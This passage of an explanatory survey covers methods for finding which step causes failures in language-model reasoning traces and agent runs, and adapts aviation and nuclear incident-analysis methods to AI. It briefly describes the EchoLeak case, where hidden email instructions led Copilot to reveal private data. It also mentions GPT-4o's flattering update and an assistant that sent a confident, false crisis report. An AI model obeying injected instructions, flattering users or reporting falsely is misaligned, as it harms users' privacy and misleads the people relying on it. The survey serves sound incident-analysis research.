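A model may also know that something is wrong and still be unable to fix it. *Grounded verification* notes that flagging a false claim helps little if the model never learned the fact, so the check must also supply the correct value. In programming, *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) found that models given test results fixed syntax and runtime errors most readily and had much more trouble with faulty logic and slow algorithms. The study counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests, even if it still failed some.

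Unreliable outside information can do harm. Reitich had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing solutions by a Mistral model that was much worse at them. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong.

Reitich also had a model revise 357 programs that had already passed their tests. The revisions broke 28 of them, or 100 when the prompt also included material from another model. A system that reran those tests before accepting each revision could have kept the working version every time.

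## How is the responsible step found?

A reviewer who knew which step was responsible for a wrong answer could repair only that step. But "the responsible step" can mean the first false step, the root-cause step, or the point after which success becomes unlikely.

One small change to the ticket trace puts these in three different places. Suppose step 1 also contains a stray remark that 25% is the same as one fifth, which is false but which no later step uses. Suppose too that someone lets the model continue 100 times from the end of each step, with these invented results:

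| Continue after | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 90 |
| Step 1 (with the stray remark) | 90 |
| Step 2 (original price is 80) | 94 |
| Step 3 (discount is 25% of 60) | 55 |
| Step 4 (60 + 15 = 75) | 6 |

The first false step is now step 1. Correcting only the remark would still give 75, so the root-cause step is still step 3. After step 3, the model recovers more than half the time, perhaps because a discount of 15 doesn't fit the price of 80 it just calculated. Success becomes unlikely only after step 4.

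*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) makes the last idea precise by looking for a point from which the estimated success rate stays at or below 0.1 for the rest of the trace. The rate has to stay low because a trace can go badly wrong and then recover. On a very hard problem, the rate may be below 0.1 before the model has written anything, in which case no step caused the low rate.

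People can look for the first false step by reading the trace, though Yeadon and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about where it was. The other two notions are about what would have happened if the trace had continued differently, and the direct way to find out is to run the model again.

### Resampling a trace

The basic procedure is simple:

1. Cut the trace after a chosen step and keep everything up to that point.
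2. Let the same model continue from there to a final answer, many times, with random sampling switched on.
3. Record the share of continuations that end with the right answer.
4. Repeat this at other steps, plot the share along the trace, and look for a drop that later steps don't undo.

Prefix probing, the method for studying answer loss, makes the model answer immediately, whereas resampling lets it finish reasoning and so shows which answer the trace is heading toward.

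The estimates are noisy. With 100 continuations per position and a true success rate near 50%, a measured rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points. The rates at two neighbouring positions have to differ by about 14 percentage points to stand out from the noise, and even then, three or four drops of that size would appear by chance in a trace of 144 sentences. Using fewer continuations also produces false zeros. If the model succeeds from a step 20% of the time, eight attempts will all fail about 17% of the time.

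The success rate also depends on which model continues the solution. As *SCAN* (2025) points out, the rate estimates that model's chance of finishing correctly, not whether the step is correct. It can be high after a false step if a strong model recovers, or low after a sound step if a weak model fails.

This matters when researchers use resampling to label steps automatically. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a common rule that counts a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. Under this rule, a step that leaves the model with only a 10% chance of success would pass 57% of the time, and step 3 of the ticket trace would almost always pass. *GenPRM* (2025) instead divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it. For step 3 this gives 55/94, or about 0.59, which at least shows that the step made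 success less likely.

Even a clear drop can come later than the mistake. In the invented figures, the largest drop, from 55 to 6, is at step 4, although step 4 only adds up the numbers from step 3.

### The effect of a single sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling to measure how much each sentence of a trace matters. They chose ten competition mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it.

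If the model nearly always writes the same thing again in the second set, comparing the two sets reveals little about what the sentence does. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations in the second set whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original, judged by a numerical measure of similarity. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of final answers differed between the two sets. One weakness is that if the model repeats itself 95% of the time, only about five of the 100 continuations are left to compare.

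By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt and backtrack mattered more than those that calculate. When the researchers made the model answer immediately instead, calculations mattered most. The difference makes sense because a calculation may change what the model can answer at that point, even if an earlier plan had already made the calculation inevitable.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits becomes four binary digits. In the correct trace, the model first heads towards 20, which is what you get by counting four binary digits for all five, and its success rate declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the rate jumps. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 doesn't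 reveal this change, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

Sentence 13 is important because it makes the trace more likely to reach the correct answer. The measure gives the size of a sentence's effect but not its direction, so an investigator looking for a mistake also has to check whether the sentence raised or lowered the success rate.

### A failure worked through

Resampling every sentence of an average trace in that study takes about 14,400 continuations. Merck (2025), in *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, found that about 100 continuations could be enough when a trace contains one clear error.

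The method assumes that the success rate has one value up to some sentence, the changepoint, and a lower value from there on. It starts by treating every sentence as equally likely to be the changepoint. After each continuation, it updates these probabilities and samples the next continuation from the point where the result should be most informative. This is like a binary search, which halves the range at each step, but with noisy results. If success were certain before the mistake and impossible after it, eight continuations would be enough to search 144 sentences.

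Merck tested this on the ten wrong traces from *Thought Anchors*. In the clearest failure, the model has to count how often the digit 4 appears in the numbers up to 488. It begins with the units place:

- Sentence 21 divides the numbers into 48 complete sets of ten and a partial set, 481 to 488.
- Sentence 22 counts one 4 in the units place of each complete set, which makes 48.
- Sentence 23 turns to the partial set.
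- Sentence 24 states that the units digits there run from 1 to 8, so 4 does not appear among them.
- Sentence 25 gives the total as 48.

The right total is 49, because the partial set contains 484. The detector picked sentence 24, where a careful reader would also put the first false step. When Merck resampled that sentence 100 times, the continuations fell into three groups, one of which made the same false claim. The model makes that claim only about a quarter of the time at this point, so the mistake in this trace doesn't mean that it is unable to list the digits from 1 to 8.

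The results for the other traces are less clear. In one, the detector chose a sentence that correctly describes a nested expression as 3(1 + the previous level). That trace later failed because it started from 4 instead of 0 or 12, but many of the other continuations failed because they kept expanding the expression until they ran out of tokens. The wrong trace for the hexadecimal problem had no clear drop. The model found both 19 and 20, and chose 20 because it decided that the question required four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit.

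The program would still report a changepoint there because it cannot report that there is none. Merck lists this as a limitation, along with the assumption of a single error. He also developed the detector on the digit-counting problem, so its success on that problem is not an independent test.

### Comparing a failed trace with a successful one

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, narrow the search in a different way, by comparing the failed trace with a successful one for the same problem. HPFA stands for Hypergraph-based Paired Failure Attribution. Its formal definition of the root cause is the step *k* given by

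*k* = min { *j* : some replacement for step *j* leads to a right answer }

To test a replacement, the model keeps the steps before *j*, puts the new step in place of the old one and generates everything after it afresh. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the model up to eight times on a problem, until there is at least one success and one failure. Drop the problem if all the attempts come out the same way.
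2. Have a language model split both traces into small steps, match the steps that perform the same operation, and record which earlier steps each one depends on.
3. Start at the successful trace's answer and follow its dependencies backwards to the first step that both traces share.
4. Take the steps that follow this shared step in the failed trace but have no match in the successful one. Repair them one at a time and regenerate the rest.
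5. If a repair leads to a right answer, name that step as the root cause. Otherwise, move further back and repeat.

The record of dependencies is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join several steps. In the ticket trace, for example, the 75 depends on both the sale price of 60 and the supposed discount of 15. If a successful trace checks its answer by taking a quarter of 80, the two traces last agree at step 2. The method would then try repairing step 3, which would change the answer to 80.

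The table shows the share of failed traces in which repairing the chosen step led to a right answer within five rounds. AgentDebug and AgenTracer are earlier methods.

| Test | AgentDebug | AgenTracer | HPFA without graph | HPFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 30.9% | 27.3% | 54.9% | 64.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 37.6% | 46.2% | 81.4% | 76.9% |
| CoQA (questions with private details removed) | 20.4% | 22.2% | 42.6% | 53.7% |
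| KodCode (programming) | 16.8% | 11.5% | 34.8% | 53.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 5.8% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 23.0% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from having a successful trace to compare with. The graph helped more on longer traces. It raised the score by 18.6 points on KodCode, where traces averaged 18.2 steps, but lowered it by 4.5 points on GSM8K, where they averaged 8.2. Building the graph is also not fully reliable, since two people reviewed 50 graphs and both approved 44.

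Zhu, Lai and colleagues report that HPFA succeeded more often than the two earlier methods in a similar running time on the two mathematics tests. Finding a successful partner takes about 1/*p* attempts if the model's success rate is *p*, whereas testing every step takes longer as traces grow. But if *p* is 5%, eight attempts produce a success only about a third of the time, so the method excludes many of the hardest problems.

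The researchers also used the results to train a smaller model that identifies a faulty step without comparing the trace to a successful one. When Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 500 mathematics problems with this model's help, it fixed 69 wrong answers and made 42 right ones wrong. When Qwen3-8B chose the step itself, it fixed 39 and made 27 wrong. These figures imply that help from the trained model repaired 67% of the wrong answers. The paper doesn't explain why the rate was only 19.3% in a separate test on 83 failures from the same benchmark.

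### Could the repair have succeeded by luck?

Under HPFA's definition, the root cause is the earliest step where at least one replacement leads to a right answer. Because the model regenerates everything after the replacement, replacing step 1 is almost the same as starting again. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. If an investigator replaces its first step with a harmless paraphrase and tries ten times, there is a 97% chance that at least one attempt will succeed. Step 1 would then count as the root cause, even if nothing is wrong with it.

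In practice, the backward search partly avoids this problem because it starts from the last point the two traces share and stops at the first successful repair, so it may never test step 1. But the procedure therefore doesn't find the step that the definition describes, and a repair at a later step can also succeed by luck.

The remedy is to compare the success rate after the repair with a base rate, which comes from keeping the original step and regenerating what follows. For the altered ticket trace, the results might be:

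| Step | Original kept | Step repaired | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 3 | 55% | 94% | 39 points |
| 4 | 6% | 92% | 86 points |

Correcting the stray remark in step 1 produces no gain, so step 1 is ruled out. Step 3 is the responsible step because it is the earliest one whose correction produces a clear gain. Correcting step 4 produces the largest gain, but step 4 only carries forward the mistake from step 3.

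About 20 continuations of each kind would usually be enough to detect a gain as large as step 3's, but detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 of each. The repair also must not give away the solution. Replacing step 1 with "the original price is 80" would produce a large gain whether or not step 1 was at fault.

Zhu, Lai and colleagues didn't report how often a plain rerun, or a repair to a randomly chosen step, would have succeeded. This matters because they selected only problems that the model had solved at least once in eight or fewer attempts. If plain reruns succeeded 20% of the time, five of them would give at least one right answer 67% of the time, about the same as HPFA's score on MATH500. HPFA's lead over the other methods is better evidence that it finds useful places to intervene, provided that each method had a similar number of attempts. The paper compares the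 methods' running times but not their numbers of attempts.

Other studies have measured how often failed runs succeed on a retry without a diagnosis. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a collection of failed agent runs in which unguided reruns repaired 6.9% of the failures, and uses that rate to separate repairs caused by the intervention from repairs by chance. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), telling a model what was wrong led to a right answer in 18.5% of 1,068 failures, but asking it to retry worked in 15.1%. The diagnosis therefore added 3.4 percentage points, and crediting it with the full 18.5% would overstate its effect about five times.

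### Failures with no single responsible step

Sometimes no single step is responsible for the wrong answer. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) distinguishes failures caused by random sampling or one wrong step from those in which the whole trace is off course. If a model has misunderstood a problem throughout, repairing one sentence may do little because the next one repeats the misunderstanding.

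*Detection Is Not Enough* tested a weak model that averaged 27.8% accuracy. A program could locate a false equation in only 32.9% of the model's failures, and in about half of those it was in the first step. That leaves about 16% of failures with a correct beginning that a repair could preserve. The count excludes failures where the model misread the problem or used the wrong method but did the arithmetic correctly.

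Two errors can also cause a failure together, so that correcting either one alone leaves the answer wrong. In such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction most reduces the chance of failure. This rule always selects a step, but correcting that step may not correct the answer. Reporting the success rates for correcting each step alone and both together would be more informative.

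### When do failures begin?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that shifts into invalid reasoning came early in failed traces, which seems to support checking the early steps first to save effort. However, the mistakes may be less early than they appear, because they measured position as a fraction of the failed trace's length, and failed traces ran much longer than successful ones, mostly after the mistake. For example, a mistake in segment 12 of a solution that needs 30 segments comes 40% of the way through, but if the trace runs on to 120 segments, the same mistake counts as coming at 10%.

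They also found that the model's uncertainty rose sharply where the reasoning first went wrong. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. This fits Merck's digit-counting failure, where the model wrote the false sentence only about a quarter of the time. But a mistake that a model makes nearly every time may not cause such a rise, because most of the probability is already on one continuation.

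Their method, GUARD, acts on these spikes. If the entropy at the start of a new segment is in the top 10% of values so far in the trace, the model writes three short continuations: one as normal, one beginning with "Wait," and one beginning with "Let me reconsider:". GUARD keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Across eight benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 61.8% to 71.3%, and two smaller models gained a little under nine points each.

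These gains are only indirect evidence about where failures begin. GUARD also stops the model from reopening its reasoning near the output limit, and in tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, removing that feature lowered the score by 6.8 points, more than removing any one of the three continuations. The alarm would go off at one segment in ten even if the first token of a segment were no more uncertain than any other, so an alarm doesn't identify a faulty step.

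Thoria, Jafari and colleagues argue in *How Language Models Fail* (2026) that not all failures begin early. In what they call committed failure, a model settles on a wrong path and later text adds little information. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, and signs of failure build up until the end.

To tell committed failures from persistent ones, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict failure from the model's uncertainty over opening stretches of 128 to 2,048 tokens, and compared them with a classifier that used the whole trace. If a shorter stretch predicted failure better, they classed the failures as committed and called the best cut-off the commitment point. Otherwise, they classed the failures as persistent. Of 23 combinations of model and test, 14 had committed failures and nine had persistent ones. The class could vary between tests for the same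 model. Qwen3.5-122B's failures were committed on competition mathematics but persistent on hard science questions.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but that count overstates the support for them. All 14 committed cases were classed as committed because an early stretch beat the whole trace, and that same result was then counted as a successful prediction. The researchers also chose the best of several cut-offs, which will often come out slightly ahead by chance when results are noisy. The average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the committed cases the advantage was within the margin of error.

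In all three combinations the researchers checked, including a committed one, agreement between repeated runs predicted failure much better than uncertainty did (about 0.78 against 0.42). This contradicts another implication of the theory, that agreement should be a poor guide in committed failure because the model would keep giving the same wrong answer.

A commitment point is also a property of a whole set of traces. It is the stretch of text from which failure is easiest to predict, and a classifier might predict failure early because it detects that the question is hard, as Bulut's did. So an investigator can't use the commitment point to work out which step of a particular trace to repair.

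### Long agent runs

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands or searching the web. The record of its run can be far longer than a reasoning trace, and repeating part of the run may mean restoring files, databases and websites to an earlier state. Researchers therefore often have another model read the record and identify the cause of the failure. Wang and colleagues note that on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, leading methods found the responsible step about 15% of the time in runs of 10 steps and almost never in runs of about 100.

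Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that judges of long runs settle on a plausible cause before they have read enough. The researchers assembled MegaRCA-Mix, a set of 50 failed runs whose records have a median length of 286,000 tokens. Each record includes the agent's actions, system logs, configuration files and the grading program's output. People labelled the first error that mattered in each run. The judge could choose which files to open.

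After the judge's first diagnosis, the researchers either asked it three times to reconsider its answer or told it three times to challenge its answer by looking for evidence it had not yet read. The table gives the scores after the first diagnosis, after reconsidering and after searching, in that order. Each benchmark has its own scoring rule, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Median tokens | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
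|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.471 / 0.479 / 0.608 | 0.356 / 0.569 / 0.569 |
| TRAIL | 100,000 | 0.482 / 0.488 / 0.543 | 0.429 / 0.459 / 0.494 |
| TELBench | 39,000 | 0.091 / 0.091 / 0.152 | 0.182 / 0.212 / 0.242 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 | 0.414 / 0.379 / 0.379 | 0.310 / 0.345 / 0.241 |
| Who&When | 2,400 | 0.373 / 0.349 / 0.349 | 0.516 / 0.492 / 0.437 |

The MegaRCA-Mix score is an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds. Opus 4.8's rise from 0.471 to 0.608 corresponds to about seven more correct diagnoses. When it was told to search, the share of key files it had opened rose from 70.5% to 98.5% over the four turns, compared with 75.6% when it only reconsidered. But GPT-5.5 improved just as much by reconsidering, so the instruction to search doesn't always explain the improvement. Searching also brought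 no gain for Opus 4.8 on the longest third of the MegaRCA-Mix records.

In one run, the agent had to arrange an event, email a friend and reschedule if the friend couldn't come. It waited 180 seconds for a reply, received none and stopped. The judge first attributed the failure to the agent giving up too soon, because the wait had taken only about three seconds of real time. It then opened the configuration file and the console log, which showed that the full 180 seconds had passed on the simulation's clock and that no reply had arrived. The fault was in the test environment, which the judge could not have determined from the agent's actions alone.

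That also suggests why the method can hurt on short runs. A judge can read all of a 2,400-token run at the first attempt, so a request to keep searching adds no new evidence and only pressures the judge to change its answer. The same problem arises when a refinement step tells a model to find faults in a correct draft. Raj and colleagues give this explanation, and it fits GPT-5.5's results, which were worse after the more insistent prompt than after the request to reconsider. But most of the losses are small. On AgentRx, GPT-5.5 went from nine correct diagnoses to seven and Opus 4.8 from 12 to 11. The only large change was GPT-5.5's fall from 65 to 55 on Who&When.

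All these scores measure agreement with labels. In MegaRCA-Mix, the labels give only the kind of fault and the part of the system responsible, so a judge can score well without identifying the exact step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that many methods define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would change the outcome, but never correct that step and rerun the agent. It proposes restoring the agent to a saved state and continuing it under two histories that differ only in the suspected cause. The Who&When Pro benchmark comes close to this. It replays a run exactly up to a chosen step and then inserts an error, and it has produced 12,326 labelled failures this way. The location of each error is certain, but inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

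Replay takes little compute when the outcome depends only on the final contents of a database. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used replay in simulated customer-service tasks to find the earliest change to the database after which the correct sequence of actions could no longer produce the right result. Most of the failures had no such change because the agent had left out a necessary action. In those cases, the best available label for the responsible step was the point where the agent gave up.

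## What do investigation methods from safety-critical industries add?

Locating the responsible step does not explain why the model wrote it, or why nothing caught it before the model answered. Investigators in aviation, nuclear power and manufacturing ask similar questions about mistakes by pilots and operators, and have developed several methods for answering them.

### Working backwards from the failure

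The simplest method is the five whys, which Taiichi Ohno described as part of Toyota's production system. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why about the answer, and continues until the latest answer is something that someone can change. Five is a rule of thumb. Suppose the prompt for the ticket problem had also told the model to check its work. The chain might then run:

1. Why did the model submit 75? Step 4 gave 75, and step 5 adopted it.
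2. Why did step 4 give 75? It added a discount of 15 to the sale price.
3. Why was the discount 15? Step 3 took 25% of 60 instead of 25% of the original price.
4. Why did the model use 60? Perhaps because 60 was the only price in the question and the prompt didn't say how to check.
5. Why didn't the prompt say how? Perhaps because its author assumed that any check would help.

The first three answers are in the trace. The fourth is a guess that needs testing, and only the prompt's author can supply the fifth.

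A common objection to the five whys is that it follows a single chain of causes. Each question gets one answer, although most failures need several conditions at once, and a different answer early on leads to a different explanation. After the first question, the investigator could have asked why the model trusted the check over step 2. That chain leads to the fact that 75 was never tested against the question, and perhaps to the model's training. Defenders reply that the chain can branch, or that investigators can combine it with a method that branches by design.

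A fault tree is one such method. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) became a standard guide. As Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues describe in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), the investigator puts the symptom at the top and works down through OR and AND gates to basic events. An OR gate joins conditions that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins conditions that must all hold. For the ticket trace:

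- The model submits 75. Any one of these is enough (OR):
  - The steps end at 80, but the answer line says 75.
  - The model had settled on 75 before it wrote the steps.
  - A check replaces the right answer. This needs all of the following (AND):
    - The model runs a check after finding 80.
    - The check takes the discount from the sale price.
    - The model accepts 75 without testing it against the question.

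The trace rules out a slip in the answer line, because 75 already appears in step 5, but it doesn't rule out that the model's answer was already fixed at 75 beforehand. If the check was at fault, removing any one of the three conditions under the AND gate would have prevented the wrong answer. The tree therefore shows three possible repairs, while the five whys led to one.

Engineers often give each basic event a probability and multiply the probabilities at an AND gate. This assumes that the events are independent, but the steps in a trace usually aren't, because the model writes each one based on the earlier ones. Resampling can estimate the conditional probabilities instead. In the invented figures for the ticket trace, 6% of continuations failed after step 2 and 45% failed after step 3. If the faulty check in step 3 were the only way to fail, the model would make that check in about 13%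 of continuations from step 2, since 13% of 45% is about 6%.

### Listing failures in advance

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the 1940s, works in the other direction. The analyst lists the ways each part of a system could fail and works out the effect of each failure. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors* that analysts then set priorities by severity, frequency and ease of detection. In the usual version, they score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores.

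For a model answering price questions, a discount taken from the wrong base might score 8 for severity, 3 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 216. Running out of tokens might score 8, 4 and 1, which multiply to 32. Its detection score is low because the software records when it happens. These products look more precise than they are because the scores only rank the failures, so a severity of 8 does not mean twice as bad as a severity of 4.

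Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, recommend a version of FMEA and other qualitative methods for systems built on language models. Conventional risk analysis multiplies the frequency of each possible event by its consequences and adds up the results. They argue that this is impractical for systems so new and complex that nobody can list all the events or estimate their frequencies. FMEA doesn't need exact frequencies, but it covers only the failures someone has thought of. A list written before Rao and colleagues' tests might well have left out the case where a model works out "True" and then answers "False".

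### From the pilot to the organisation

An investigator can identify every condition inside a reasoning trace and still miss the conditions around it. In 1990 the psychologist James Reason proposed what became known as the Swiss cheese model, which grew out of work on nuclear power plant operators. In the model, each layer of an organisation is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's last mistake, and others are latent failures, which may lie dormant for weeks or longer.

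Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (HFACS), objected that the theory left the holes undefined. They developed HFACS to define them, starting from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. Investigators use it to look for causes at four levels. The aviation examples below are Shappell and Wiegmann's, and the last column applies the levels to the ticket trace.

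| Level | Aviation | Ticket trace |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | A crew is so absorbed by a burned-out warning light that it misses a fatal descent | Step 3 takes the discount from 60 |
| Preconditions | Fatigue, poor communication | The prompt asks for a check but doesn't say what to check |
| Unsafe supervision | Someone sends two inexperienced pilots into bad weather at night | No program or second model tests the answer |
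| Organisational influences | Budget cuts reduce training and flying time | Training and grading reward only the final answer |

Each level requires different evidence. An investigator can find out whether the prompt contributed by running the problem with and without the instruction to check. They can see whether a missing test mattered by adding one that applies the discount to the proposed price. Answering questions about training requires the developer's records or a comparison between versions of the model.

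The question about grading is also a reason to investigate traces with right answers, which nobody would normally do. If the model had made the same faulty check but ignored its result and submitted 80, a grader that reads only the final answer would have marked the trace right, and training would have rewarded the faulty check too. An investigator who studies only failures would miss such a trace, so measuring how common the faulty check is requires looking for it in traces with right answers as well.

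### Accidents as failures of control

HFACS sorts causes into levels but shows little of how the levels interact, which is the focus of CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). CAST rests on STAMP, a theory Nancy Leveson set out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In STAMP, an accident happens because the people, organisations and machines that should have kept a system within safe limits did not do so, which is possible even if no part breaks.

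MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair Flight 5191. In 2006 the aircraft took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. The runway was too short, but nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The analysis, by the Comair pilot and human-factors expert Paul Nelson, starts with the safety constraint that the system should have enforced, which was that aircraft must not use the wrong runway. For everyone who had some control over this, the investigator records their responsibilities, their unsafe actions, what they wrongly believed and the context. Part of the result looks like this:

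| Who had control | Unsafe action | Belief | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Took off from runway 26 | They were on runway 22 | Darkness, fatigue, an inaccurate airport chart |
| Air traffic controller | Cleared the take-off without confirming the aircraft's position | The aircraft had reached runway 22 | One tired person covering both tower and radar |
| Airline | Left a local airport notice out of the flight papers | The airport's recorded broadcast would include it | Bankruptcy |
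| Airport authority | Marked a changed taxiway with only minimal signs | Following federal guidelines was enough | Three inspections had found full compliance |

The airline relied on the broadcast, but the tower had not put all the local notices on it. An investigator looking for the earliest mistake could miss this, because the danger came from a mismatch between two organisations' arrangements. CAST also limits the scope of an investigation, because the investigator adds another person or organisation only when this helps explain a failure of control already found.

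In the ticket problem, the constraint might be that the system must not submit a price unless a 25% discount brings it down to 60. The model, the prompt writer, any checking program and the developer could each help enforce it. The prompt writer may have believed that telling a model to check its work makes it run a useful test. The developer may have had no feedback about faulty checks in traces that end with the right answer.

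STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a sister method of CAST, is used to find hazards before an accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways an action can be unsafe: nobody takes it, someone takes it and it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or too short a time. A model's check can fail in any of these ways. The model may skip the check, use the wrong base, check only after submitting the answer, or stop before testing both 80 and 75.

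Mylius notes that CAST and STPA both model who controls what in the same way, so a developer that had already done an STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly after a serious incident. Investigators have used CAST on cases including the Fukushima nuclear disaster, the Boeing 737 Max and the 2008 financial crisis. However, Mylius demonstrates only STPA, so the benefit of CAST for investigating AI incidents remains a proposal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP is as useful for AI systems. It also warns that the more detailed an analysis becomes, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

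### Versions for AI agents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt human-factors methods to AI agents. They divide causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how someone built the agent: its training data and feedback, the training method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its inputs and tools.
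- Contextual factors belong to the particular use: an unclear task, a tool that is unavailable, or a web page with false or malicious text.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

In the ticket trace, overlooking the words "after a 25% discount" would be an error of observation. Treating the discount as a quarter of 60 is an error of understanding, and choosing 75 over 80 without a test is an error of decision-making. Writing 75 on the answer line after concluding 80 would be an error of action.

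These labels are hypotheses until someone tests them, so Ezell and colleagues also set out which records could reveal each kind of cause.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, log of changes to the system | Yes | No | No |
| User's prompt, outside information, details of tools | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning trace, responses and actions, times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
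| Exact version, random seed, sampling temperature, access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The records in the last row are mainly for rerunning the agent. One entry seems too strict because Ezell and colleagues don't count the user's prompt as evidence of cognitive errors, although a reader often needs it to see that the model misread the problem.

Their main case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The scaffolding did not filter out the instructions, which is a system factor, and the attacker could put an email in the inbox, which is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is less clear. The model may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. There isn't enough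 public information to tell which happened, and the two errors would probably need different fixes.

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) argues that an incident report should also record how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Wu investigated 22 failures in one personal-assistant system and divided the causes into a trigger, an amplifier that spread the problem and a concealer that hid it. In one case, a logging bug saved an error page where the system expected news. A language model then wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face and sent it to the user, while all the automated tests still passed. The error page was the trigger, the logging bug let it spread, and the report's fluency helped hide it.

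The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and people reading the output discovered about 70% of them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under such a policy, the records from the start of a 60-day failure would be gone before anyone noticed the failure. However, Wu's percentages come from a single system, and its two operators, Wu and an AI model, classified the failures without independent reviewers.

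Seegers and colleagues had language models apply the older methods to 12 past software faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. One model built fault trees and causal graphs, and another used the five whys and two similar techniques. Others examined the code and its history. Another program then combined and ranked their explanations. The full system placed the faulty file among its top three suggestions in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with eight for a single model with the same tools. Its median cost per case was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single model.

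This is weak evidence that the investigation methods helped. The group located the fault more precisely than the other system in four cases and less precisely in two. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 69% of the time. The group also had a larger budget and different prompts. When the researchers discarded each model's contributions in turn, the group's best location for the fault became less precise in eight cases without the fault-tree model and in five without the five-whys model. Fault trees may therefore have contributed more here, but each model used several techniques.

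The study also shows how hard it is to judge an explanation. Two engineers who knew the actual repairs rated the top three explanations. One accepted at least one explanation in nine cases, and the other in four.

Safety researchers have compared investigation methods directly. For example, a team including Stanton and Salmon applied eight methods to the collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian. No published study appears to have applied such methods to reasoning traces and compared the results with ordinary error labels.

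### Objections from within safety science

Many safety researchers reject the idea of a root cause. Shappell and Wiegmann write that accidents have no single cause and that even naming a "primary" one is problematic. The MIT course calls the search for one "root cause seduction". The search gives investigators an illusion of control, so they fix the symptom and leave the process that produced it. Ezell and colleagues describe an example from AI, an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial, and said that together they might have caused the problem.

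The objection is weaker against the idea of a root-cause step, because an experiment can identify that step without ruling out other necessary conditions. In the ticket trace, correcting step 3 would fix the answer, but so would testing 75 before submitting it. The objection does apply if someone treats the step as a full explanation and trains the model only on discounts, when the fault is a general tendency to rely on unsuitable checks.

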